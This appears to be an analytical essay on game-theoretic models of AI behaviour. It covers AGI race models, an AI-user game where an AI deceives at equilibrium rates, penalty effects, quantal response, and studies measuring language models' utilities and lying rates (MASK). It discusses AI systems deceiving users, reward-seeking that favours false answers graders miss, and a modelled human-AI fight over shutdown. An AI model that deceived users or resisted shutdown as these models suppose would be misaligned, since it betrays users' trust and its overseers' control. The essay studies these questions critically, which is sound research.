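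Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, go further by leaving the payoffs as letters. In their model, two countries can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to safety. The first to succeed gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than a half, of being first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's average payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before *c* is subtracted. If this gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 but not if *c* is 3.

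Abraham and colleagues present both outcomes and the condition that separates them, which is a good answer to the charge that the modeller has picked the equilibrium. A reader can supply different beliefs and get a different result. But the outcome depends on quantities nobody has measured, so the reader still can't tell which one to expect.

### Who plays, and what they can do

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral", which is fair for the parameter values but less so for the choice of actions. Their model assumes that one of the two countries will develop AGI, so neither can choose to prevent it, and that development at the normal pace carries none of the catastrophic cost. In the LessWrong post, both sides can pause, and then nobody builds anything. Someone who thinks that a pause is possible, or that even careful development could be catastrophic, can't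 express that view by changing *A*, *B*, *c* or *x*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the United States and China the option of sabotaging each other. Starting from a one-round prisoner's dilemma, Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

Nuclear weapons show how much the choice of which actions to model matters, even when the players and the technology stay the same. In the LessWrong post's example, building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Building alone is then worth 1, neither building is worth 0, both building is worth −1, and being the only country without weapons is worth −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries build. The game changes when the choice is whether to fire the weapons, because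 the other country can retaliate. A country that strikes first then gets −2. If both strike, each gets −4, and a country that holds back while the other strikes gets −5. Neither wants to strike unless it expects the other to, so the game is a stag hunt and peace can last. An analyst who considered only the first game might have concluded that nuclear rivals were bound to reach the worst outcome, and missed the peaceful equilibrium that the ability to retaliate had created.

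The same problem can arise in the small game between an AI and its user. Suppose the original payoffs stay the same, but the AI can also decline to answer, which is worth 2.5 to it whatever the user does. Declining is always better for the AI than honesty, which is worth 2, so it never answers honestly.

The choice of players is also disputable. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player, as theorists of war often do with countries, and suggest that many copies of an AI with identical goals might act as one too. Yet they argue that the company that owned the AI would make the first human decision. That company would keep most of the benefit of shutting down a misaligned system, while everyone else would share the risk of retaliation. Its payoff for attacking might therefore be higher than humanity's, so a model of humanity's choice might not predict the company's.

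Defenders can reply that modellers publish their players and actions along with the payoffs, so critics can challenge those too. Abraham and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the game might change if the second country to develop AGI had the advantage, if the countries had different payoffs or moved at different times, or if AGI might never arrive. Still, a missing action is harder to spot than a doubtful number. A reader can ask whether each payoff in a table is reasonable, but has to know something about the real situation to notice that an action is missing.

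### Prediction and hindsight

Some game theorists don't think games should be used for forecasting. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, describes game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, "and not as an attempt to predict behavior". Rubinstein (2026) recalls that he never thought of a model as a tool for prediction, or as something researchers could test or calibrate, and that he came to see economic models as fables. On this view, better measurements wouldn't turn a game into a forecast.

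Rubinstein's position is about the purpose of game theory, and it doesn't show that a model with well-measured payoffs would predict badly. Researchers can find that out only by comparing predictions with behaviour. His argument that a good model should describe the relevant factors as the players perceive them is more useful to a forecaster. In the AI race, the chance of catastrophe in the table should then be the one that leaders believe in, even if they are wrong. The LessWrong post follows this approach when it cites the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which would be enough to make the race a stag hunt if they also thought catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But their estimates don't show how they compare those outcomes.

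Critics also object to how confidently modellers report their results. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* said the models show that humans and AIs "will be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma" by default. The 2026 version says they "will likely be trapped". The newer wording is more careful, but the payoff table doesn't support it either. To call a prisoner's dilemma likely, a modeller needs to know how probable it is that the real payoffs produce one, and a single table can't show that. Defenders could reply that "likely" rests on the surrounding argument about law and incentives. In that case, the forecast depends on that argument, and the mathematics adds no further support.

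A related objection is that modellers can find a game to fit almost any outcome after the fact, so fitting an outcome doesn't count as predicting it. If the United States and China keep racing, that fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which neither trusts the other. If they agree to slow down, that fits both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma with many rounds. Abraham and colleagues show how restraint can arise in a repeated game where countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress while they wait for AGI. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, and accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 1 if it did arrive. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium as long as a country earns at least about 0.11 more per round by joining in restraint than by accelerating alone.

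The remedy is to choose the game and its payoffs in advance and to look for cases where rival models predict different behavior. If a country in the AI race were sure that its rival had stopped, a one-round prisoner's dilemma predicts that it would build, while a stag hunt predicts that it would stop too. Observers can't run this test until a reliable inspection system lets each country verify what the other is doing, and until then the race is poor evidence for either set of payoffs.

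### Measuring before forecasting

A modeller can treat assigned payoffs as a hypothesis, without accepting or dismissing them outright. The modeller can work out what the payoffs imply and use the result to decide what to measure, but has to find out whether the payoffs are right before predicting what a real system will do. On this view, Salib and Goldstein can say that humans and AIs would fight if the payoffs were like those in their table, but they would need evidence about actual payoffs to say that a fight is likely.

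How much a researcher must measure depends on the claim. A researcher can predict that some deception will occur in the small game with evidence only of how the AI and its users rank the outcomes. Predicting a rate of 25% also requires knowing how the effort of checking compares with the harm it prevents.

The main objection to this position is that it rules out forecasts where people most want them. Nobody can measure the payoffs of an AGI that doesn't exist, and governments may have to make decisions about it before anyone can. If they don't use a model, they will rely on informal judgements that are just as untested. That is a good reason to use models in planning, especially to identify policies that would work across several sets of payoffs, but not to treat one set as a forecast. The objection is also much weaker for AI assistants, which already have hundreds of millions of users. Researchers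 can observe how those assistants behave and how often people check their answers, so modellers have less excuse for forecasting deception from invented payoffs.

The critics' main charge, that the assigned payoffs decide the conclusion, is strongest if small changes in the payoffs produce large changes in the predicted behaviour. Even a stable prediction will fail if AI systems have no consistent preferences for the payoffs to represent, or if they have preferences but don't play the equilibrium. The same doubts apply to users, since few modellers have measured what people gain by accepting an answer or lose by checking it. Forecasters in other fields have also relied on payoffs chosen by judgement, and their record is evidence of how far to trust the method.

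## How much the predicted behaviour moves when the payoffs change

In the small game between an AI and its user, the AI deceives at a rate of *k*/*L*, where *k* is the cost of checking an answer and *L* is the harm from acting on a deceptive one. Any error in the payoffs passes straight through to the prediction. If a modeller sets *k* twice too high, the predicted rate of deception is twice too high as well. With *L* kept at 4, a modeller can get almost any rate by choosing *k*:

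| Cost of checking (*k*) | AI deceives | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | −4 |

In the last row, the payoff the user loses by checking equals the harm that checking prevents. The user therefore has no reason to check unless every answer is deceptive, and the AI deceives every time.

Suppose the modeller's best guesses are the original values, 1 for *k* and 4 for *L*, but each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Then *k* lies between 0.5 and 2, *L* lies between 2 and 8, and the rate of deception lies between 6% and 100%. The rate reaches those extremes only if both guesses are wrong by the full factor of two, in opposite directions. If errors within those limits are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the rate has a 50% chance of being between 17% and 38%, and a 90% chance of being between about 10%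 and 65%. A factor of two is a modest allowance, because checking a date may take ten seconds and checking a legal argument an hour, and the harm from a wrong answer varies at least as much.

The user's rate of compliance depends on the AI's payoffs. Let *h* be the AI's payoff for honesty, *t* its payoff for undetected deception, and *s* the size of the penalty when the user catches the deception. Setting the AI's average payoffs from honesty and deception equal, as before, gives a compliance rate of (*h* + *s*)/(*t* + *s*), which is two thirds with the original payoffs.

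The AI's payoffs affect its own rate of deception only when their order changes. Suppose a developer trains the AI to value honesty more, so that *h* rises from 2 to 3.9. The AI still prefers undetected deception, which has a payoff of 4, and still deceives 25% of the time, while the user's compliance rises to 98%. If *h* then rises to 4.1, deception drops to zero. A modeller's small error in *h* would therefore not affect the predicted deception rate unless the true and estimated values were on opposite sides of 4, in which case the prediction would be wrong by 25 percentage points.

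If the payoffs change but both players' rankings of the outcomes stay the same, the general prediction is still some deception and some checking. However, the predicted rate of deception can be anything between 0 and 100%.

### Why a heavier penalty leaves deception unchanged

In the small game, raising the AI's penalty for being caught deceiving from 2 to 6 leaves deception at 25%, though most people would expect it to fall. Compliance rises from 67% to 80%. Because users check less often, the deceptive answers they act on rise from 17% to 20% of all answers. Users' average payoff stays at 2 because what they save on checking exactly offsets the extra harm.

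Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived the same result for speeding. Drivers prefer to speed when no police are nearby and to obey the limit otherwise. The police prefer to enforce the limit only when people are speeding, because enforcement is costly. This produces the same cycle as the game between the AI and its user, with drivers in the AI's position and the police in the user's. A bigger fine makes drivers slow down at first. The police then patrol less, and drivers speed up again until the old rate of speeding returns.

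Rewards for good behaviour have the same effect as penalties in this model. Tsebelis shows that making life better for people who obey the law also leaves the crime rate unchanged and reduces enforcement. To reduce violations, a government has to change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring. In the AI game, that means making answers easier to check, for example by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. If *k*, the effort of checking, falls from 1 to 0.2, deception falls from 25% to 5%, but the user still checks a third of answers.

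Tsebelis attributes the usual intuition to what he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, named after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. A driver commits it by treating the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed, like the chance of rain, even though the police respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis argues that economists made the same mistake when they claimed that heavier penalties deter crime.

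Tsebelis's evidence is weak. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime or to estimate the size of any effect. That doesn't show that penalties have no effect. Tsebelis himself points out that an effect would be hard to see because places with more crime may adopt harsher penalties, making the two appear to rise together.

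The result also started a dispute among political scientists about whether Tsebelis's game was the right one. Bianco argued for a repeated game instead of a single round in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that changing a player's own payoffs leaves that player's behaviour unchanged in some mixed equilibria but not in others. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more elaborate models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with more than two strategies, and got the same result from both.

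The predicted effect of a heavier penalty for deception depends heavily on how the game assumes checking is decided. In the small game, users check only when it seems worth it to them at the time, so they check less as soon as deception becomes rare, and raising the penalty from 2 to 6 doesn't change how often the AI deceives. A company that audits its AI might instead commit to checking a fixed share of answers, whatever it finds. If it checks 25% and the payoffs stay the same, a penalty of 2 makes deception worth 2.5 to the AI on average, while honesty is worth 2, so the AI always deceives. With a penalty of 6, deception is worth only 1.5, so the AI never deceives.

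### What people do in experiments

People don't behave as the mixed equilibrium predicts when their own payoffs change. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play several versions of matching pennies for money, once each. In the basic version, the winner got 80 cents and the loser 40. The matchers, who won when the sides matched, and the mismatchers, who won when they differed, both chose heads 48% of the time, very close to the predicted 50%.

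Goeree and Holt then raised the matcher's prize for matching on heads from 80 cents to 320 and changed nothing else. In equilibrium, the matcher should still choose heads half the time, because the matcher's choices have to keep the mismatcher indifferent and the mismatcher's payoffs haven't changed. But 96% of matchers chose heads. When the prize for matching on heads was 44 cents, only 8% did.

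| Prize for matching on heads | Matchers choosing heads: predicted | Observed | Mismatchers choosing heads: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The theory did much better for the mismatchers, who seem to have guessed that matchers would go for the large prize and avoid the small one. But it failed for the matchers, and the surprising result about penalties depends on that part of the theory. If AI systems behaved like these matchers, a heavier penalty for getting caught would reduce deception, as most people expect. However, the players played only once, and in Tsebelis's account the police and the drivers need time to adjust to each other. An assistant that answers the same users for months is in a different position, so the experiment is better evidence about first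 reactions to a new penalty than about where behaviour would settle.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested an inspection game in which an authority could pay to inspect an individual, who chose whether to comply with a standard. Standard theory predicted that fines for violations would increase compliance and that bonuses for compliance would reduce it. Fines did increase compliance, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

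The prediction about fines follows, without contradicting Tsebelis, if the authority keeps the fine and pays the bonus itself, because both then change the inspector's payoffs. In the small game, if the user receives 4 in compensation for each deception they catch, checking becomes more attractive and deception falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the user instead pays the AI a bonus of 1 whenever a check finds an honest answer, checking becomes less attractive and deception rises to 40%. A modeller who gets the size of a penalty right but is wrong about who receives the money will therefore predict the wrong rate of deception.

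### Players who make mistakes

Many economists explain results like Goeree and Holt's with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It assumes that players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often than cheap ones. As *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) explains, it also assumes that each player correctly allows for the mistakes of the others. In the most common version, called logit, the chance that the AI deceives is

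e^(λ*D*) / (e^(λ*D*) + e^(λ*H*))

where *D* and *H* are its average payoffs from deception and honesty, and e is about 2.718. The number λ (lambda) measures how sensitive a player is to differences in payoff. At zero, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If λ is 1, a player picks the worse of two actions 48% of the time when it is worse by 0.1, 27% of the time when it is worse by 1, and less than 1% of the time when it is worse by 5.

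In the small game, *D* depends on how often the user complies, and the user's choice follows the same formula, with payoffs that depend on how often the AI deceives. Solving the two equations together gives these rates:

| λ | Deception, penalty of 2 | Deception, penalty of 6 | Compliance, penalty of 2 | Compliance, penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 26% | 13% | 49% | 61% |
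| 10 | 23% | 22% | 65% | 79% |
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 67% | 80% |

The heavier penalty halves deception when λ is 1 but makes almost no difference when λ is 10. So a modeller can't tell whether penalties work without knowing λ, which isn't in the payoff table.

The scale of the payoffs also matters in the logit formula. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged, but it changes the logit prediction as much as multiplying λ by ten. With a penalty of 6 and an original λ of 1, this would raise the predicted rate of deception from 13% to 22%. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) states more generally that rescaling the payoffs changes the logit response, while adding a constant to every payoff doesn't.

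Rescaling one player's payoffs can also change the result. If λ is 1 for both players and the penalty is 2, multiplying only the AI's payoffs by ten lowers predicted deception from 26% to 11%. A modeller who uses a single λ for both players is therefore treating their payoff scales as comparable, probably without meaning to. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) presents a model in which the players' sensitivity adjusts to the payoffs, so rescaling everyone's payoffs leaves the prediction unchanged. Halving one player's payoffs still changes the prediction in the paper's example, a game about when to stop a shared pot from growing.

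A researcher could estimate λ from behaviour instead of assuming it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, and adjusts each estimate for payoff size so that games with different scales can be compared. It also warns that λ is hard to separate from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, because both enter the mathematics in the same way. An estimate made at one temperature may therefore reflect the provider's settings as much as the model's preferences, and might not apply to a product that runs the same model at another temperature.

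### A theory that can fit almost anything

Quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental data well, but a good fit may be only weak evidence for the theory. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2003) proves that if the modeller can choose the distribution of the players' errors, the theory can match any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, in any game with a finite number of actions. This holds even if the errors for different actions are independent and each averages zero.

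The small game illustrates their proof, which works by construction. Suppose researchers find that users comply with 95% of answers and that the AI deceives in 3%. On the assigned payoffs, deception would be worth 3.7 to the AI on average and honesty only 2, so the AI ought to deceive most of the time. To keep those payoffs, the modeller adds a random error to the AI's valuation of honesty. The error is +2 on 97% of occasions and about −65 on the other 3%, so it averages zero. Honesty then seems to be worth 4 on 97% of occasions, which beats 3.7, and about −63 on the rest. The AI is therefore honest exactly 97% of the time. A similar error accounts for the users' behaviour, so the assigned payoffs fit the data perfectly.

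Haile and colleagues point out that, by the same result, researchers can't infer anything about payoffs from behaviour in a single game unless they restrict the errors. Without such restrictions, every set of payoffs is consistent with the observed rates. If an assistant deceived in 3% of its answers, that rate alone would not show how much it values honesty.

The logit formula is much more restrictive because it has only one adjustable number, λ, and it can fail. In Goeree and Holt's game with the 320-cent prize, no single value of λ predicts that more than about 85% of matchers will choose heads, but 96% did. Matching both players' behaviour exactly requires a λ about six times as large for matchers as for mismatchers. Haile and colleagues describe a similar case, in which McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found that one λ didn't fit their experiments and proposed a separate one for each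 player. Changes like these improve the fit but make the theory harder to refute.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by placing conditions on behaviour instead of on the errors. The two substantive conditions are that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that they choose an action more often if its average payoff rises while the payoffs of the other actions stay the same. Goeree, Holt and colleagues later developed a version in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* that doesn't require a particular formula and predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

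The condition that players choose better actions more often is enough to make the small game testable without knowing λ. If the AI deceives less than 25% of the time, complying is the user's better action, so the user should comply more than half the time. If the user complies less than two thirds of the time, honesty is the AI's better action, so it should deceive less than half the time. Apart from borderline cases, only two combinations satisfy both players' conditions:

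- the AI deceives less than 25% of the time, and the user complies with between half and two thirds of answers
- the AI deceives between 25% and 50% of the time, and the user complies with less than half of answers

The finding of 3% deception and 95% compliance would then count against the assigned payoffs, or against the assumption that better actions are more common. But even this version allows any rate of deception up to 50%, so it can rule out some payoffs without predicting a precise rate.

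Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare behaviour across related games. If the distribution of errors stays the same when one payoff changes, the theory predicts which actions will become more common. That assumption could be wrong, since people may take more care when the stakes are higher. Still, it lets a modeller make a comparative prediction that an experiment could refute, which a close fit to a single game doesn't.

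### Small errors in the payoffs

A modeller may be able to argue that each assigned payoff is off by no more than some small amount. In the small game, if each of the user's payoffs could be off by up to 0.25 on a scale from −4 to 4, the gap between complying with an honest answer and checking it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 1. The gap for a deceptive answer could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 instead of 3. The predicted rate of deception then lies between 12.5% and 37.5%, which is a wide range for such small errors.

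The general prediction of some deception and some checking holds as long as every payoff is off by less than 0.5. The smallest gap that matters is the difference of 1 between the user's payoffs for complying with an honest answer and for checking it, and two errors of 0.5 in opposite directions would close it. The user would then have no reason not to check everything, and the AI might never deceive. A modeller can find this limit for any payoff table by halving the smallest difference between the payoffs a player compares.

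Economists have also studied players who are unsure of their own payoffs. In a robust game, each player knows only that the payoffs lie within certain limits, and picks the action that does best in the worst case. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, compare the equilibria of such a game with those of the nominal game, which is the same game without the uncertainty. They prove that if the players used their robust equilibrium strategies in the nominal game, none of them could gain more than a certain amount by changing only their own strategy. That amount measures the player's loss from being uncertain. Under some conditions on the payoffs, the robust equilibrium also moves smoothly towards a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

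Suppose a user knows that checking lowers their payoff by 1, but knows only that the harm from a deceptive answer is between 2 and 8. The true harm is 4. A user who plans for the worst acts as if it were 8, so the AI deceives 12.5% of the time instead of 25%. This user checks more than they need to and could gain about 0.17 on average by always complying. A modeller who knew the true payoffs, but not what the user believed about them, would predict twice as much deception as occurs.

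The guarantee is about payoffs, and strategies that are close to equilibrium in payoff can be far from it in behaviour. If the user complies half the time, neither player could gain more than 0.5 by switching, at any rate of deception from zero to one half. So even if we proved that real players are within 0.5 of the best they could do, we would know little more about how often the AI deceives.

Larger uncertainty can also produce new kinds of outcomes. Crespi and colleagues give an example with two identical competing firms. Without uncertainty, the game has one equilibrium, in which both firms produce the same amount. It has several equilibria when there is enough uncertainty, and in some of them one firm produces more than the other. An analyst who solved only the nominal game would miss these unequal outcomes.

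When players move in turn, small disagreements about which payoffs are possible can also matter. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) compares two ways of responding to a surprising move. Players who use forward induction treat it as a clue to what the other player wants and will do next. Players who use backward induction may treat it as a mistake and reason from what is still to come. Predictions based on backward induction survive small disagreements about the possible payoffs, but those based on forward induction may not. For example, a user who sees an assistant volunteer an easily checked source might use forward induction to infer that it must have nothing to hide. A model that relies on such inferences has to assume that the AI and the user agree almost perfectly about what an AI could want. That is a strong assumption, because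 most users have no settled view on the matter.

### Exact rates from chosen payoffs

In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) derive precise rates of behaviour from payoffs they chose. They argue that an AI trained to achieve a goal with a human partner may learn to compensate for the partner's other aims, sometimes deceptively. For example, if a doctor likes to perform interesting surgery and tends to exaggerate how ill patients are, the AI may learn to report that patients are less ill than it has estimated. An appendix illustrates this with a game in which the user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or deceptive. The AI sends either plain data or data with a recommendation, and the user chooses between two responses. Swaminathan and Danks assign all the payoffs "for concreteness" and report that the honest AI makes a recommendation in 117 of 118 interactions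 and the deceptive one in 44 of 59, or about 75%.

These rates come from finding the beliefs about the AI that would make the user indifferent between the two responses, so they depend on the user's payoffs and the share of honest AIs, which is about 60% in the example. The user gets a payoff of 0.6 for giving the second response to a deceptive AI's recommendation. If that payoff were 0.7, the predicted rate at which the deceptive AI makes recommendations would be 49% instead of 75%. If it were 0.5, the method would give a negative probability, so no such mixture would exist.

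The published rates aren't an equilibrium even with the original payoffs. For both kinds of AI to mix their messages, the user's responses must make each kind indifferent between sending plain data and adding a recommendation. Swaminathan and Danks solve the equations for this and find that the user must give the first response to a recommendation with probability 59/37, or about 1.6. A probability can't be greater than 1, so no user behaviour could make both kinds of AI willing to mix as reported.

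Solving the game again with the listed payoffs gives equilibria in which the honest and deceptive AIs always send the same message. In one, they send plain data and never make a recommendation. The user has no reason to think the sender is deceptive and gives the first response, which is worth 2 to the honest AI and 1 to the deceptive one. Neither AI has a reason to switch, because a recommendation could never bring it more than 0.7. In the other, both always make recommendations, because the user would take plain data as a sign of deception.

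The mixture would be possible if the deceptive AI got 0.2 instead of 0.7 when the user gave the second response to its recommendation. The user could then make both kinds of AI indifferent, and rates almost identical to the published ones would be an equilibrium. Always sending plain data would still be an equilibrium, so it would be impossible to tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect.

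The main argument of *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* doesn't depend on this example, since an AI could learn to compensate for its user whatever the game's right solution is. But Swaminathan and Danks also interpret the rates, writing that the AI systems "consistently showed a preference for aiding users through recommendations". In the equilibrium where both kinds of AI send plain data, neither kind ever makes a recommendation.

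## Whether AI systems have payoffs that could match the assigned ones

Trying other payoffs in the small game shows how much the prediction changes, but an assigned payoff can be wrong only if a true value exists. The game gives the AI 2 for honesty, 4 for undetected deception and −2 for detected deception. These numbers could represent the reward the AI received in training, the commercial interest of the company that sells it, or the preferences the AI shows when it has to choose.

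The training reward, the company's preferences and the choices an assistant makes when asked can rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose a coding assistant has introduced a bug and can either admit it or say that the code works. If graders in training tend to miss such bugs, the training reward is higher for saying that the code works. The company may prefer an admission, because customers leave when they find bugs later. If a researcher asks the assistant to choose between the two, it might also choose to admit the bug, whatever it does in practice.

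Whose payoffs the modeller needs depends on who makes the choice in the model. In Cheng and Reshidi's model of sycophancy, a company decides in advance how its AI will turn estimates into answers, so the payoffs should be the company's. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the AI chooses each report and collects the fee. Real fees go to the company, so the fee can represent the AI's payoff only if training has given the AI a tendency to act in the company's interest.

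A company's interest can also reverse while the AI stays the same. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) compares two ways of charging for an assistant. A provider that charges a flat subscription saves money when answers are short, while one that charges by the token, the unit of text that language models process, earns more when they are long. If a provider switched plans, its payoff for a long answer would reverse immediately, but the model would go on answering as before until somebody retrained it or changed its instructions.

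### Reward and goals

During reinforcement learning, people or a grading program score a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more common. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to the rewarded output. On his account, the trained model need not pursue reward and may not represent it at all.

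Suppose graders reward accurate answers. An AI system could earn those rewards because it aims at accuracy, because it aims to please the reader, or because it has picked up habits that usually go with accuracy, such as citing sources. These may all produce the same behavior in training, but they lead to different behavior when a user would be happier with a false answer. Models of AI honesty are meant to predict what happens in such cases.

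The main reply to Turner is that training selects for reward-seeking. Graders make mistakes, so a model that had worked out what graders reward would outscore an accurate model whenever graders preferred a wrong answer, and further training would favour reward-seeking. This is most plausible for capable models that know a lot about how developers train them. But it isn't inevitable, because training can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a model that learned early to answer honestly might rarely try anything else.

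Even if a model sought reward, a modeller couldn't just copy its payoffs from the reward scheme. Most of its answers go unscored after training ends, so its behaviour would depend on what it then treated as a high score. A modeller could follow Friedman's argument and treat the model as if it maximised the training reward, without claiming that it wants anything. That is reasonable when users' requests closely resemble the training tasks. To apply the assumption to other requests, the modeller would need a record of successful predictions.

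### Fitting payoffs to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values", and try to recover those values from the model's choices. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 language models. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

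This gives a percentage for each pair. A model might choose a kayak over a horse 84% of the time, for example. Mazeika and colleagues turn the percentages into utilities, another word for payoffs, by assuming that the value of each outcome varies around an average from one choice to the next. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average values μ*x* and μ*y* and variances σ*x*² and σ*y*², the model chooses *x* with probability

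Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%. If they differ by 2, it is 98%. A computer then searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices.

The researchers measured coherence by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The researchers also tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting, and accuracy rose with model size.

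The spacing between these utilities reflects how consistently the model chooses. A mixed equilibrium needs payoffs whose spacing comes from choices between gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The two spacings can differ, since a model that picks honesty over deception every time might still need only a small inducement to switch. Mazeika and colleagues tested for a difference by including gambles among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each gamble's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, and the gap shrank as models became more capable. The fitted utilities may therefore suit a mixed equilibrium for some capable models, but a modeller would still have to test them on the relevant gamble. In the small game, that means testing the choice between an honest answer and a lie with a one-third risk of getting caught.

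The researchers then asked questions without limiting the model to two options, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 37% of the time. These rates are high for questions with many possible answers, but predicting that the largest models will always choose their best option could still be wrong in nearly 40% of cases. The answers are also only statements about what a model would do.

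### The value models place on honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used the same method to study why some models lie more than others. They give a model a reason to make a false claim, for instance in a press statement, then ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes. They count a lie if the claim contradicts the belief. Among ten leading models, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

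In an appendix, Ren and colleagues added 20 outcomes to the list from *Utility Engineering*. Half described honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash, and half described dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect to close a deal. To measure how much each model values honesty, they fitted utilities to its choices and subtracted the average utility of the dishonest acts from that of the honest ones. They excluded models whose fitted utilities were less than 80% accurate, because a utility function doesn't describe those models' preferences well.

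Among the remaining models, those that valued honesty more lied less. The correlation was −0.52 across all examples, and excluding those on which a model had no consistent belief made it stronger. So the measured value of honesty has some connection with behaviour under pressure, which suggests that the forced choices aren't meaningless. The result doesn't extend to the excluded models, so a modeller who wants to use it must first show that a utility function describes the product in question.

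A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one of them is honest because it values honesty. Some developers may train harder than others against lying, and the same training may teach a model to pick the honest option in a questionnaire. Size could also contribute to the correlation, because Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest.

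The correlation also doesn't give the payoffs of a single model. People who say they value fitness probably exercise more than people who don't, but we can't infer from that what would make a particular person skip a run. The honesty measure is an average over 20 situations, and a model with a high average could still prefer to lie to close a deal. Most of the dishonest outcomes also don't specify whether the deception is detected, so we can't use them to separate the payoff of 4 for undetected deception from the −2 for detected deception. And because each model's utilities have their own scale, comparing the differences across models assumes those scales are comparable.

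A better test would make one model value honesty more and measure whether it then lies less. A method from Mazeika and colleagues could be used to make that change. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Because training can change a model's preferences in this way, a payoff measured in one version of a model may be out of date after the next round of training.

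### Rewording, reordering and context

If a model's preferences are to serve as payoffs, they should stay similar when the questions change in ways that don't affect the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in seven languages, with typing errors, in different wordings, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of software engineering tasks. The models' utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

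Some of GPT-4o's choices depended on the order of the options. When it had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders helped the fitted utilities predict other choices.

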